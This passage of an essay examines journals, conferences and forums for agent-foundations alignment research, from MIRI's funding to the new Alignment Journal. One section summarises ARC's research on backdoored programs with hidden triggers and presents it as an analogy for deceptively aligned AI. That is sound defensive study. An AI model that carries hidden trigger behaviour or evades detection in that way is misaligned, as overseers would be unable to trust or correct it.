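Academic incentives and the choice of question both seem to have helped some of this work get published. Turner was a doctoral student when he published on power-seeking at NeurIPS, Levinstein held an academic post when he and Soares wrote for the *Journal of Philosophy*, and Thornley published on the shutdown problem as a philosopher. They had reasons to learn what referees wanted and to put up with revisions. They also tended to choose questions that referees already recognized, so their success doesn't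 show that every part of agent foundations would have been accepted with more effort.

MIRI's funding depended little on publication. The 2017 grant rested on a private review of logical induction, in effect the funder's own peer review, even though TARK had published a version three months earlier. Open Philanthropy (2019) then added $2,652,500 over two years, which brought the three grants to a total of about $6.9 million. The 2019 award came three months after MIRI announced that it would keep most results private, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. A university group could hardly expect its main funder to renew support after hearing that the group would stop publishing.

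MIRI did have to persuade other donors. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that any further increase would depend partly on outside support, so that Open Philanthropy wouldn't provide more than half of MIRI's funding. But there is little reason to think those donors wanted journal articles either. With such weak incentives to publish, even a moderately awkward venue could put authors off, so the small number of academic publications doesn't show that the venues were closed to them.

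### The forum as a substitute

Researchers who didn't need academic credit still wanted readers, and they found them on the Alignment Forum within hours. According to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, an ideal forum spreads results almost instantly, lets the most interested people volunteer as reviewers, and allows authors to update their posts. An ideal journal gets an expert to read a neglected manuscript carefully, makes the author compare the work with the existing literature, and gives authors less reason to write for non-experts.

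The comments on MIRI's announcement at LessWrong, the forum's sister site, show the strengths and weaknesses of this kind of review. A commenter, John Maxwell, noticed that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses. One was the mathematical sense of finding the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value, and the other was an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Maxwell suspected that the two have little in common and that the shared word was causing unnecessary confusion. A deconfusion essay needed this kind of comment, but nobody in the thread replied to it. An author who ignored the same point from a referee would have risked rejection.

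In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to bring more careful review to the Alignment Forum. They asked readers to suggest posts, studied a few in depth and published long reviews, hoping to learn enough to write guidelines for an official review process. One review covered Demski's research agenda on how an AI system could learn norms from imperfect human feedback. The project was unofficial and depended on three people's spare time, and the forum never adopted formal peer review.

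The project shows that some people in the field wanted peer review, whatever they thought of journals. But a forum review couldn't affect whether a post was published, because the post was already public, and its author didn't have to revise it in response. The reviewers also got little credit for work that took far longer than writing a comment.

The forum therefore substitutes well for a workshop but poorly for a journal. Its readers know why the Löbian obstacle matters, which few NeurIPS reviewers do, and they can find a flaw in an argument the same afternoon it is posted. They are less likely to know if an economist solved a similar problem decades ago, because most of them learned the subject from the same posts as the author. Outside reviewers complained most about this unfamiliarity with earlier work.

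### A preference for work that sounded like AI

A MIRI researcher has suggested that the process of turning ideas into papers was always biased towards work that was more about AI. The researcher believed that even *Embedded Agency* hadn't mentioned AI at all before editing. The bias supposedly weakened as agent foundations gained stable funding and people stopped relying on it to solve most of the alignment problem.

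If this is right, the published papers give a distorted picture of what the researchers were thinking about, because the ideas least likely to be written up were general ones about agency. Those ideas might have interested philosophers or biologists more than people at an AI conference.

Academic venues often seem to have encouraged researchers to play down their work's connection to AI. The paper on higher-order logic kept only traces of its AI motivation, Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper doesn't discuss alignment, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* starts from a puzzle that philosophers had argued about since 1978. Donors and alignment researchers wanted to know what an idea had to do with AI, while specialist referees wanted a problem from their own field. An idea that was too general for the first audience and too strange for the second could easily have never been written up. Outsiders can't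 count such ideas, so the evidence that this happened is mostly an insider's memory.

The list of publications is short partly because very few people were doing the research. The same researcher estimated that an average of around four people at MIRI had been doing agent-foundations research publicly over about a decade, which comes to some 40 person-years of work. If each of them had published one paper of their own every two years, the total would still have been only about 20.

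## Earlier venues founded for work that others did not reward

Agent-foundations researchers' complaint that referees overlook clarification has a precedent in theoretical computer science. In 2008, ten researchers in that field protested that its conference committees gave little weight to concepts and treated technical simplicity as a drawback. Scott Aaronson, one of the ten, posted the protest on his blog as *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory*. The others included Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Richard Karp, all leading figures. The debate that followed was mostly about the field's two top conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) and the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS).

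The ten signatories used "conceptual contribution" to mean one that an author can explain briefly and with little notation, but that changes how people understand a subject, such as a new problem or a new way to model a familiar object. Experts who have absorbed such a contribution find it obvious and forget that it wasn't obvious before. The signatories wanted anyone who dismissed a paper as obvious to face the question "was it obvious to you before reading this article?" Soares made nearly the same point about deconfusion ten years later.

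### Objections to the 2008 statement

Many commenters agreed with the statement, and some described their own experiences. Maleq Khan wrote that he and his colleagues had submitted a simple method several times, and that only one reviewer had counted the simplicity in its favor. FOCS had earlier published a more complicated method with a much worse bound. But authors are poor judges of why their own papers were rejected, and Jonathan Katz asked what evidence there was that technical papers were easier to get accepted than conceptual ones.

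The mathematician Henry Cohn doubted that experts usually find important ideas obvious in hindsight. His test case was 1980s cryptography. One of its central ideas is that an encryption method is secure if no efficient eavesdropper can tell which of two messages it hides. The idea is simple once stated, but experts know it isn't obvious because they have to teach it to every beginner. Cohn suspected that when experts call an idea obvious, they often mean that it was already in the air and nobody had written it down. If he is right, a referee who calls a deconfusion paper obvious may be making a fair criticism. However, Cohn was considering ideas that had succeeded decades earlier, and experts had since watched many students struggle with them. A referee who has only just met an idea has had no such reminder that it isn't obvious.

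A commenter called Kirk objected that theorists don't fully understand a statement until they can prove it, and that they have no special skill at predicting what will change the minds of economists or physicists. Kirk also described a familiar trick of replacing a hard problem with an easier one that sounds the same, solving the easier one, and presenting the result as progress. This is a danger for deconfusion work, but requiring proofs doesn't remove it, because the proof about the easier problem may be valid. A referee can spot the trick only by judging whether the easier problem captures what mattered about the hard one.

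A commenter called Piotr suggested that committees prefer safe papers to conceptual ones because places are scarce, which could happen without any prejudice against concepts. Submissions to STOC and FOCS had risen dramatically over ten years, while the number of accepted papers had stayed level or fallen. A committee can easily see the value of a paper that solves a known problem, but most new models turn out to be useless, and nobody can tell at the time which ones will be useful. Piotr proposed accepting more papers, and Aaronson agreed, suggesting an increase from about 80 to 100 or 120. By this reasoning, conceptual papers would do badly at any very selective conference, even one with well-written criteria.

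In Paul Beame's experience, program committees were good at accepting papers that introduced new research problems. But if a paper presented a completely new approach to an old problem but proved only known results, authors and committee members would search for a "little sliver of improvement" to justify accepting it. Papers without one were presumably less likely to be accepted.

Goldreich tried to answer the demand for evidence. In *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?*, Goldreich (2009) argued that the conferences had turned into competitions, which favor technical difficulty because reviewers can assess it more easily than the importance of an idea. By his rough grades, a paper with a 6 or 7 for difficulty and a 3 or 4 for its conceptual message often got in, but one with a 4 for difficulty and a 7 for its message rarely did. These grades were his impressions, and he admitted that he couldn't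 prove that competition had increased. Two years later, in *On the status of intellectual values in TOC*, Goldreich (2011) compared the motivations given in STOC papers over three decades and found signs that curiosity and understanding had come to carry less weight. The study is better evidence than an anecdote, but Goldreich interpreted the texts himself and already expected a decline.

He also quoted a useful correction by Salil Vadhan, another of the ten signatories. Vadhan thought a paper's difficulty had nothing to do with its value, and that committees should ask how much they learn from it. A hard proof may teach a lot, but it deserves credit for what it teaches, just as an easy one does. Vadhan's standard would therefore suit deconfusion work well.

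### A conference for concepts

Goldreich and his allies founded a conference, Innovations in Computer Science (ICS), which first met in Beijing in January 2010. Six of the ten signatories sat on its steering committee. ICS asked for papers with "a strong conceptual message", such as a new concept or model. Its selection rules favored first steps in new directions over conclusive work in established ones, and allowed the committee to question authors before deciding. ICS planned to accept only about 30 papers to leave time for discussion, and panels would comment on each paper's main message. Tsinghua University's theory institute paid the airfare, hotel and registration fee of one author per paper.

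Not everyone was pleased with ICS. Aaronson joked in *The Two-Conference Solution* that the field should be split into two peoples, each with its own conferences. Luca Trevisan worried that ICS would replace one imbalance with another and penalize "necessary, hard, and unglamorous technical work". Goldreich saw no such danger in the near future and promised to fight it if it arose.

Sterling (2010), who spoke at ICS 2010, writes in *Guest Post on ICS 2010 (1 of 3)* that he found the talks unusually accessible and felt less pressure to include a "Mandatory Scary Formula Slide" in his own to prove that he could do rigorous work. Two of the papers he liked best are close to agent foundations because they deal with agents who can't think forever, which is also the starting point of logical induction. Joseph Halpern, the founder of TARK, and Rafael Pass defined games in which using more computation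 lowers a player's reward. Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam studied a more specific model in which a player's reward loses value the longer they think.

Goldreich was less satisfied. In January 2010 he said that the first meeting had not met his hopes. He liked the program, which seemed more conceptual, but he thought the committee's work still showed the competitive attitudes he had wanted to escape.

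### Whether the conference kept its purpose

The conference became Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) in 2011. According to *Innovating an Innovative Conference on Innovation* (2011), the Association for Computing Machinery began to sponsor it that year. In its 2017 call, ITCS still asked for "a strong conceptual message". By 2024, it was asking for bold or innovative agendas that "could be conceptual, technical, or methodological", so a purely technical paper now qualifies.

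The 2026 ITCS committee accepted 118 of 325 submissions (36%), about four times as many papers as the founders had planned for (*17th Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science Conference*, 2026). Speakers got roughly ten minutes each. Some of the titles refer to definitions, such as *Differential Privacy from Axioms*, but many refer to better bounds or faster algorithms for known problems, which STOC and FOCS also publish.

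ITCS has added a best-paper award for its 2027 meeting. In 2009, Goldreich cited the introduction of such awards at STOC and FOCS as his most objective evidence that the two conferences had become too competitive.

Still, the conference hasn't abandoned its original purpose. In its 2027 call, it welcomes "a bold, even if preliminary, vision" and promises to value simple writing highly. At each session in 2026, the chair gave a short "rant" about what was new in the papers, so authors weren't the only people explaining why their work mattered. In keeping with its aim of rewarding concepts, the conference also published both of the fairness papers that NeurIPS now cites as examples.

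ITCS has also published alignment theory from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit whose founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who secretly alters a program so that it gives a wrong answer on a particular input, called the trigger. A defender sees the program and an input, and has to tell whether the input is the trigger. The main idea is to require the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

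It matters that the trigger is chosen at random. Suppose the altered program differs from the original on one input in a million. A defender who tries it on 1,000 random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing only correct answers, and can use them to train a fresh copy of the original. If the copy is right on 99% of inputs, it has a 99% chance of being right on a random trigger, in which case it will disagree with the altered program and expose the attack. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for one among the 1% of inputs that the copy gets wrong.

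*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a preprint by Christiano and colleagues, proves that defense against backdoors works whenever the defender can learn the original program from examples. It also proves that the reverse is false when computing power is limited. For decision trees of moderate size, defending is strictly easier than learning. For general circuits of moderate size, efficient defense is impossible if programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell the scrambled versions of two equivalent programs apart. The preprint concludes that the notion of defense is simple but leads to "a rich array of strategies".

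ARC explained its interest in the problem in a forum post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A system that behaves well throughout training but badly in some rare situation is much like a program with a trigger. The conference paper's keywords are backdoors, machine learning, a standard theory of learning, and obfuscation, none of which refers to alignment. MIRI's paper on higher-order logic shows a similar division between academic paper and forum post.

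The backdoor paper shows that ITCS will accept a new definition from alignment research, and it went to a community that could judge it competently. But the definition came with theorems linking it to two subjects theorists already cared about. ITCS requires "clear proofs of all central claims", and even Goldreich held that a conceptual message without technical details lies outside science. *Embedded Agency* would be no easier to place at ITCS than at COLT. One alignment paper is also weak evidence of how often ITCS accepts such work, and none of the 118 titles from 2026 mentions alignment.

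### Distill

The founders of the journal Distill wanted academic credit for explanation. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), one of its contributors blamed what he called research debt on the pace of machine learning, where most researchers write more than one paper a year and many of the papers are badly written, soon outdated or wrong. Distill collected the most important ideas and explained them properly, often with diagrams that readers could manipulate. It said its articles were distinguished by "outstanding communication and a dedication to human understanding". The journal used peer review, appeared in Google Scholar and offered $10,000 prizes.

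Distill's editors reported that the journal had over a million readers in a little more than a year and averaged 23 citations per paper (Distill, 2018). That average would have put it in the top 2% of indexed journals, though the editors noted that a small journal can more easily publish only papers that have an impact.

The editors put Distill on hiatus in July 2021. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), they gave up the theory behind the journal, that researchers would write more explanations once they could list them as real publications. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and Distill's status as a journal did not sway conservative ones. The main obstacles for authors were the enormous effort such articles took and the shortage of people good at both science and design, rather than the lack of a venue.

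Volunteer editors with other jobs did much of the work, spending more than 50 hours on some early articles to improve the diagrams and writing. They also found it hard to be both mentor and judge, because they might have to reject an article after helping its author for weeks. Authors sometimes offered to make such an editor a co-author, which would have been fair credit for the work but would have created a conflict of interest.

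Because so few people wrote in this style, many of Distill's best contributors were its own editors. Critics took the editors' articles as a sign of corruption, and Distill held back several that the editors thought readers would have valued. A journal for agent foundations would have the same problem, because the field has only a few dozen active researchers and those best able to edit the journal are also the most likely to write for it.

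The hiatus statement is frank, but its authors were exhausted and had no comparison group. They couldn't know how many hiring committees had quietly given an author credit for a Distill article. Their point about effort applies only partly to agent foundations, because a Distill article had to be built almost from nothing, whereas agent-foundations researchers already write long explanations of what used to confuse them and post them for free. Their point about institutions is more discouraging. A new journal can certify that a clarification is good, but a university department that didn't value clarifications before may still not give the author credit.

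In a remark that anticipated a later experiment, the statement said that reviewers of Distill's discussion articles worked far harder than usual when they felt that the paper mattered and that people would see their review as a contribution in itself.

### The first ILIAD proceedings

ILIAD began as a free five-day conference in Berkeley in August 2024, with tracks on agent foundations and several other mathematical approaches to alignment. About 120 people came. Most of the program was an "unconference", in which participants propose and run their own sessions.

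The organizers had heard several times that publishing proceedings was an enormous amount of work, but they went ahead. They worried mainly that too few people would submit papers. Enough did, and Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel were happy with the overall quality of the nine workshop papers they published. The reviewing went less well. Each author who submitted a paper had to review two others, assigned at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. The organizers also struggled to apply a consistent standard, and the work was a burden because none of them had made it their first priority. These problems contributed to the delay of more than eight months.

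Random assignment is especially harmful at a meeting that covers several subjects. If the papers had been spread evenly over four subjects, and each author could judge only papers in their own subject, a reviewer would have had about a 75% chance of being unqualified to judge an assigned paper. Both of a paper's reviewers would have been unqualified about 56% of the time.

### ODYSSEY and its reviewer abstracts

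The organizers changed nearly everything about the reviewing for the second conference, ODYSSEY, held in August 2025. They aimed to choose reviewers by expertise and interest, and to finish within two months. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 to the reviewer who wrote the "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the accepted paper. The founders of Alignment, a journal that grew out of the proceedings, put the total at roughly $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each plus the abstract.

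The standard for acceptance changed too. In a comment on the plans, Jess Riedel wrote that the question was whether at least a few researchers would find a paper significantly more useful than what already existed, not whether it was novel enough to "deserve" publication. When someone asked about a paper that would sort out the many definitions of "agent" in different fields, Riedel said the organizers would love to see one. Such a paper would contain no new result, and few of the conferences and journals that agent-foundations researchers usually consider are set up to evaluate it. Riedel was also willing to accept imperfect reviews of worthwhile papers if the alternative was no review, since reviewers could admit their uncertainty in the abstract.

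Reviewers were instructed to write abstracts of 150 to 500 words that would help someone decide whether to read the paper. They were to avoid an overall verdict and to describe a weakness exactly instead of calling something "weak". Authors and editors could ask for changes. The organizers had feared quarrels over the wording, but there were very few.

One published example covers a paper about very large neural networks with random settings. The paper shows that such a network behaves like a random function if the operation applied at each unit has an average output of zero. It uses this result to propose a conjecture, roughly that if such a network never gives an all-negative output, there must be a short explanation of why. The anonymous reviewer called the mathematical result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results, but one that is nonetheless useful", and then explained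 what the conjecture would mean for people who try to understand how networks work. Selective conferences would often reject a paper for being a "straightforward extension".

### A paper with anticlimactic proofs

Abram Demski's contribution to ODYSSEY is a harder case because its value is almost entirely conceptual. In it, Demski returns to the question of when an agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) would choose not to modify herself, and tries to replace the strong assumptions that Demski and colleagues needed in *Understanding Trust* with an account of how an agent communicates with her later selves.

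An agent who wants her later self to press the left button could rewrite that self to press left whatever happens, or she could leave it a message. If she can leave a message and expects her later self to follow it, rewriting gains her nothing. Demski calls this kind of communication a "release valve" for pressures that might otherwise lead to self-modification, so his definition of a fair decision problem requires that such messages be available. His first theorem is that in certain fair problems, an agent who believes she will follow her own advice never strictly prefers to modify herself. His second gives conditions under which that belief is self-fulfilling.

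A referee who scored this paper for the difficulty or surprise of its theorems would probably reject it. In his signed reviewer abstract, Daniel Herrmann warns that readers who want new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic" because "the contribution is conceptual clarification through formalization". He thinks the definition of fairness is perhaps more significant than the theorems. Decision theorists find it hard to compare their theories because most tests already assume what is in dispute, and an agreed definition of a fair problem might give them a better test. Herrmann therefore credits Demski with working on a gap that MacAskill had pointed out.

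This is very close to the report that Soares said no AI venue would take. Herrmann tells readers in advance that the proofs are simple and that the value lies elsewhere, so they have no reason to feel cheated by the simplicity. An ordinary acceptance doesn't convey this, and an author who wrote it about his own paper would sound as if he were making excuses.

Herrmann's abstract is also quite critical. He describes the formalism as dense and the assumptions as strong, since agents must recognize other instances of themselves and coordinate with them. He also questions how the paper handles an example with two copies of an agent, one of whom sees red and the other green. Demski's framework treats them like a single agent who might see either color. A supporter of UDT will find this natural, but someone who thinks agents should update on what they see will object that both colors appear when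 there are two copies, whereas a single agent who sees red knows that green didn't happen. Herrmann concludes that the framework is of limited use for deciding between UDT and its rivals.

Demski seems to have taken this point seriously. In *Coherent Care*, written while he was planning his next theorem, he says that he keeps thinking about friends who are not yet convinced of UDT. The ODYSSEY paper may clarify what UDT's supporters mean by fairness, but it gives a reader who rejects UDT little reason to accept it.

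A reviewer abstract only reduces the obviousness problem. It comes after acceptance, so it can't help a paper that reviewers have already dismissed as obvious. The instructions to reviewers also don't include a question about what they believed before reading the paper, which is what the signatories of 2008 wanted to know. Herrmann was unusually well suited to review this paper, since he had led the agent-foundations track at the first ILIAD conference and knew the problem and its history. His abstract shows that a competent insider can explain the value of a clarification, but not that an outsider would have seen that value or that a philosophy department would count the paper in a hiring decision.

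### Demand, reviewers and workload

ITCS and ILIAD both received enough submissions, which is some evidence of demand for such venues. The ITCS submissions are hard to interpret, because a theorist with a strong technical paper has good reason to send it to a respected conference that accepts more than a third of submissions, whatever its founders intended. ILIAD's submissions are clearer evidence, because its proceedings carried no prestige and authors had little to gain from them except the review.

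Finding reviewers is much harder for a small field. ITCS 2026 had a committee of 42, including the chair, and could draw on a large community for more reviewers. ODYSSEY's organizers planned for about 25 submissions. At 2.5 reviews each, a proceedings of that size devoted only to agent foundations would need about 62 reviews, or nearly two from each of the 35 or so people invited to the field's conference at Carnegie Mellon. Many of those people would have written the papers or be friends with people who had. Outside reviewers could help, but they need more time to learn why the questions matter.

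Payment may help with that. Reviewing 25 papers at $850 each would cost about $21,000, which is small compared with the grants MIRI once received. But that doesn't include paying editors, whose unpaid work wore out Distill's team and delayed ILIAD's first issue. ODYSSEY's reviewers sent their first reports promptly but answered follow-up questions slowly. The organizers couldn't tell whether the first reports were prompt because of the money or the conference deadline, and they had not yet paid anyone when they described the experiment.

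The organizers changed the choice of reviewers, the payments and the form of the published review all at once, so the two ILIAD issues can't show which change mattered. The lack of disputes is also weak evidence, because even if 14% of papers led to a serious dispute over the reviewer abstract, a venue would have about a 5% chance of publishing 20 papers without one. The organizers chose which three abstracts to publish as examples, presumably picking good ones.

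A direct test would be to repeat the NeurIPS consistency experiment with two committees reviewing the same conceptual papers, one using ordinary criteria and the other using Vadhan's question of how much a reader learns. None of these venues has tried this, so nobody knows how many papers like Demski's an ordinary committee would have accepted.

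## What a suitable venue would require

The experiences of earlier authors, referees and editors suggest that agent foundations would need six things from a venue:

1. An acceptance criterion that a definition or problem statement can meet. NeurIPS and COLT mostly want a method or a theorem as well.
2. Reviewers who can tell a precise concept from a vague one.
3. A check against earlier literature. MIRI's referees in both computer science and philosophy named relevant work that the authors had missed.
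4. Credit that universities recognize, or authors with academic careers will go elsewhere.
5. Enough good submissions, from a field with a few dozen active researchers.
6. A defense against volume, now that language models make papers cheap to produce.

Some of these requirements conflict. For example, universities are more likely to give credit for papers in a strict technical journal, but such a journal will reject early, half-formal work that would benefit from competent review.

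The Alignment Journal, which grew out of the ILIAD proceedings, is the obvious candidate to test against the list. Its founders, who first called it Alignment, wanted to publish work on a subject that they thought had no good venue among existing conferences. They began by inviting selected authors. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in a post titled *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open to everyone. At that time the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published, so the test mostly covers its rules.

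### What the journal accepts

The Alignment Journal asks for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A paper reporting only that a new training method raises one model's score on an honesty test from 78% to 80% would fail this standard, because it would have nothing to report without that model and that test. The paper on goal misgeneralization would do better, because readers who had never heard of CoinRun could still use its distinction between an agent that fails incompetently and one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

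Agent-foundations papers pass this test easily, since most of them involve no model or dataset. The demand that a conceptual argument be "precise enough to be wrong" is harder to meet. The claim that a definition captures a familiar idea can be wrong, even though a definition by itself is neither right nor wrong. For example, *Understanding Trust* says that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other. A critic could object that an agent that doesn't care at all what the other does also has no wish to modify it, yet few people would call that trust. Demski and colleagues could restrict the definition or accept that such indifference counts as trust, and a referee could assess either answer.

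The journal's examples of suitable claims are theorems, impossibility results, formal frameworks, protocols with analyzed guarantees, and conceptual arguments. Problem statements aren't on the list, but an author could probably still publish a problem statement by arguing that the obvious solutions fail, as Thornley did for the shutdown problem. MIRI's statement of corrigibility is much vaguer and would have little chance of being accepted.

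Papers that fit the scope must then meet three criteria: correctness, insight and value. Correctness requires authors to state each caveat as prominently as its seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary. Demski already does this with his weakest assumptions. Insight means advancing "principled understanding of intelligent systems". It doesn't strictly require novelty, so a good synthesis of existing work can qualify.

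The Alignment Journal's value criterion will probably cause the most trouble. Under it, at least some alignment researchers should find a paper "the most valuable thing to read now". A handful of readers is enough, which helps a small field, but "now" fits foundational work poorly, since such work can take years to prove useful, as category theory did. Reviewers also tend to disagree about importance. In the Discovery Stack pilot study (Krummel, 2026), reviewers scored manuscripts separately for quality and impact, and across 162 reviews the quality scores were more consistent than the impact scores. The journal's editors could have avoided these problems by judging correctness alone, but they think other outlets already serve papers that might be useful to someone someday.

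The most helpful rule for agent foundations may be the one on negative results. The editors want more of them, including refutations, counterexamples and attempts at formalization "that failed for an articulable reason". FDT lacks an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output. Someone who tried three natural accounts and showed exactly where each failed could submit that as a paper. NeurIPS's stricter rules for negative results would probably exclude it. If such failures stay in private notes, the next researcher will spend months rediscovering them.

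The editors decline some kinds of paper without review, including benchmark and dataset papers, evaluations of what models can do that offer no theoretical advance, surveys without deep synthesis, and agenda or position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. *Embedded Agency* would be a borderline case. It sets out an agenda, but its explanation of why theories built for Alexei fail for Emmy is a conceptual contribution by most standards.

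Papers must also advance the understanding of AI specifically. One reader of the journal's plans thought "alignment" was too narrow a label, because much foundational work isn't about giving AI systems human values. Some of it is about which systems would be safe for other reasons, for instance. The editors list agent foundations and decision theory among their topics, so this work is welcome despite the journal's title. But they are unlikely to review cognitive science for now, and a general theory of agency that applied equally to bacteria and companies could still be hard to place.

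### Who reviews, and for how much

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. Kosoy's research is the closest to agent foundations. The others include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who has modeled when an AI system would let people switch it off; Benjamin Van Roy, who studies reinforcement learning; the mathematician Daniel Murfet; and the philosopher Seth Lazar. The senior editors usually recruit an action editor for each paper, and the full board hears appeals.

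Seven advisers give strategic advice but don't normally handle papers. They include Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI; Vincent Conitzer, who co-wrote the 2023 TARK paper on bounded rationality; Scott Aaronson, who posted the 2008 statement on conceptual contributions; and Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy when it reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. Few groups would be more likely to understand why the Löbian obstacle matters, but the editors still need referees with time to read the papers.

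Authors can suggest reviewers, but an editor typically invites at most one. The journal also lists each paper publicly once it passes the first screening, and anyone can volunteer to review it. A specialist in Vingean reflection can therefore easily find the one paper about it, as bidding used to allow at NeurIPS. However, people can also work out which papers the journal rejected, which may put off authors from fields where rejections are private. On 22 October, the journal had filled three of the nine reviewer places on its four listed papers.

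A rolling submission schedule should help too. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave up its single annual deadline because assigning every reviewer at once meant choosing them for their availability and not necessarily their expertise.

The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers. In spring 2026 the founders of Alignment proposed a base fee of $100 plus $20 a page, not counting appendices, and twice that for an excellent review. They would add $100 for each week by which a reviewer beat a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract, which the journal now calls a review summary. The base fee for a 20-page paper is $500, so:

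- a standard review within three weeks earns $500 + $100 = $600
- an excellent review within two weeks, plus the reviewer abstract, earns 2 × $500 + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

They thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable because they estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

This formula suits long papers with routine arguments better than short papers with new definitions. Yudkowsky expected the most important ideas to have cores about three paragraphs long. The base fee for a standard review of a five-page paper would be $200, which comes to $5 an hour if an outsider needs a 40-hour week to think of rival definitions and compare their implications. The founders suggested that pay could also depend on a paper's difficulty and the editor's discretion, and pay for reviewing conceptual papers would have to depend on these as well.

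The founders themselves raised most of the objections to paid review. Other academics might see it as a way for researchers to "pocket philanthropic money". Editors might pay their friends too generously, or reviewers might quarrel over what counts as excellent. Some government researchers and foreign students can't accept the money, although they could direct it to a charity. The founders said they would treat the payments as an experiment, and change or scrap them if they had bad effects.

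The suspicion of self-dealing is the most serious of these worries, because in agent foundations the same few dozen people will be authors, editors and paid reviewers. Two of the journal's rules should help. An adviser can act as an ombudsman for complaints against editors, and the founders planned to publish reviewers' names by default when a paper is accepted. Outsiders could then see who reviewed accepted papers, but not who reviewed rejected ones, so a hostile reviewer could still block a good paper anonymously.

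### Earlier work and isolation

None of the three criteria explicitly requires authors to discuss earlier literature. A referee could reject a false claim about causal decision theory as incorrect, but a paper that never mentioned David Gauthier would break no rule. The reviewer abstract is supposed to explain how a paper relates to earlier work, so in practice the check depends on finding a reviewer who knows that work.

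Software that matches papers with reviewers works poorly across fields that don't cite each other. As the Alignment Journal's post on adapting to AI explains, even programs that compare the meaning of papers often learn from citations which subjects are related. If economists and alignment researchers study the same problem under different names, such a program may treat their papers as unrelated. A language model can recognize that the problems are the same and suggest an economist as a reviewer. An editor can dismiss a poor suggestion in a few seconds.

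Authors can do the same search before they submit. If someone described FDT to a current model and asked who had defended something similar, the answer would very probably include Gauthier. Researchers outside universities have less excuse than they did in 2017 for missing the obvious predecessors, though someone still has to read Gauthier and work out what he got right.

A specialist journal could also isolate the field further. Authors who can publish among people who share their assumptions have less reason to learn what someone like Schwarz would object to. Because the journal is archival, a decision theory paper published there can't also appear in the *Journal of Philosophy*, where most decision theorists would be more likely to see it. Levinstein and Soares instead presented FDT directly to philosophers.

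Work can also move from a conference to the journal if the author extends it substantially. The editors say, for example, that new theoretical results are a sufficient extension but proofs omitted from the conference version are not. That would exclude a version of the logical induction paper that only restored the proofs TARK had no room for. The rule keeps authors from publishing the same result twice, but it also means that nobody at the journal would check those proofs. The reviewers make the final decision on whether an extension is large enough.

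The journal's editors hope to reduce isolation by recruiting reviewers and authors from neighboring fields. One reader complained that their announcement seemed to address regulars of LessWrong, with phrases such as "core bet" and "counterfactually positive impact". An editor replied that they hadn't meant to address only that audience, that this was just how they talked, and that they would try to sound more conventional. The complaint is small, but a busy economist who feels like an outsider from the announcement's first paragraph will probably decline to review a paper on an unfamiliar subject.

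### Credit

The Alignment Journal's founders planned to meet the formal requirements for academic credit. Articles would have permanent identifiers that libraries and databases can track, the journal would have a registered serial number, and neither authors nor readers would pay. Archival status also helps because universities give less credit for papers that an author may still publish elsewhere.

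Prestige takes longer to build. The Sooty Empiric's *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, warns that academics will judge researchers by where they publish, though its author doubts that journals are good guides to quality. The effect partly sustains itself, because people send what they think is their best work to the best journals. A doctoral student with a good theorem about agents would take a considerable risk by sending it to a journal that has yet to publish anything. The student could instead try NeurIPS, which accepts about one paper in four and which every hiring committee in computer science knows.

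The Alignment Journal's founders acknowledged that archival status would put off some authors. They hope that a well-known board, awards such as paper of the year, and informative reviewer abstracts will make up for it. They doubt that badges from a new journal will do much for a good reviewer's reputation, and expect signed abstracts to do more.

The journal has more to offer people who would otherwise publish only on a forum. The Sooty Empiric notes that never trying peer review can count against a researcher. For someone with ten good posts on the Alignment Forum and no publications, even an obscure peer-reviewed article is an improvement. A conservative department might still not count it, as Distill's editors learned.

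The wish for credit also limits what the journal can publish. A reader asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, including ideas that weren't yet clear even to their author. An editor answered that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor for that field. The editor added that publishing work with less objective standards is risky for a new technical journal, because seeming even slightly soft could hurt it. Separate sections for mathematics, experiments and philosophy might help, but would be hard to get right.

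The editor also saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and invited the reader to collect examples of papers the journal should publish. The reader proposed Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, but conceded that some of the reader's own more speculative essays probably couldn't go in a journal.

This excludes much deconfusion work. Soares wrote that precisely naming a problem is half the battle, and most of the work of naming it happens before anyone has an argument precise enough to be wrong. But a referee can do little for such work except say that it isn't clear yet, and people on a forum can say that the same day.

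A journal also has to last long enough to build a reputation. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided additional funding. NTT Research, where managing editor Jess Riedel works, gave in-kind support. Principles of Intelligence, the nonprofit that also houses ILIAD, is the legal sponsor until the journal can become independent.

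When a reader asked about funding from AI companies, an Alignment Journal editor thought it would bring too much risk of bias but was open to considering personal donations from their employees. The founders planned to pay reviewers but not editors. Distill also relied on volunteers, who became exhausted, though the Alignment Journal has staff for software and operations.

### The first submissions

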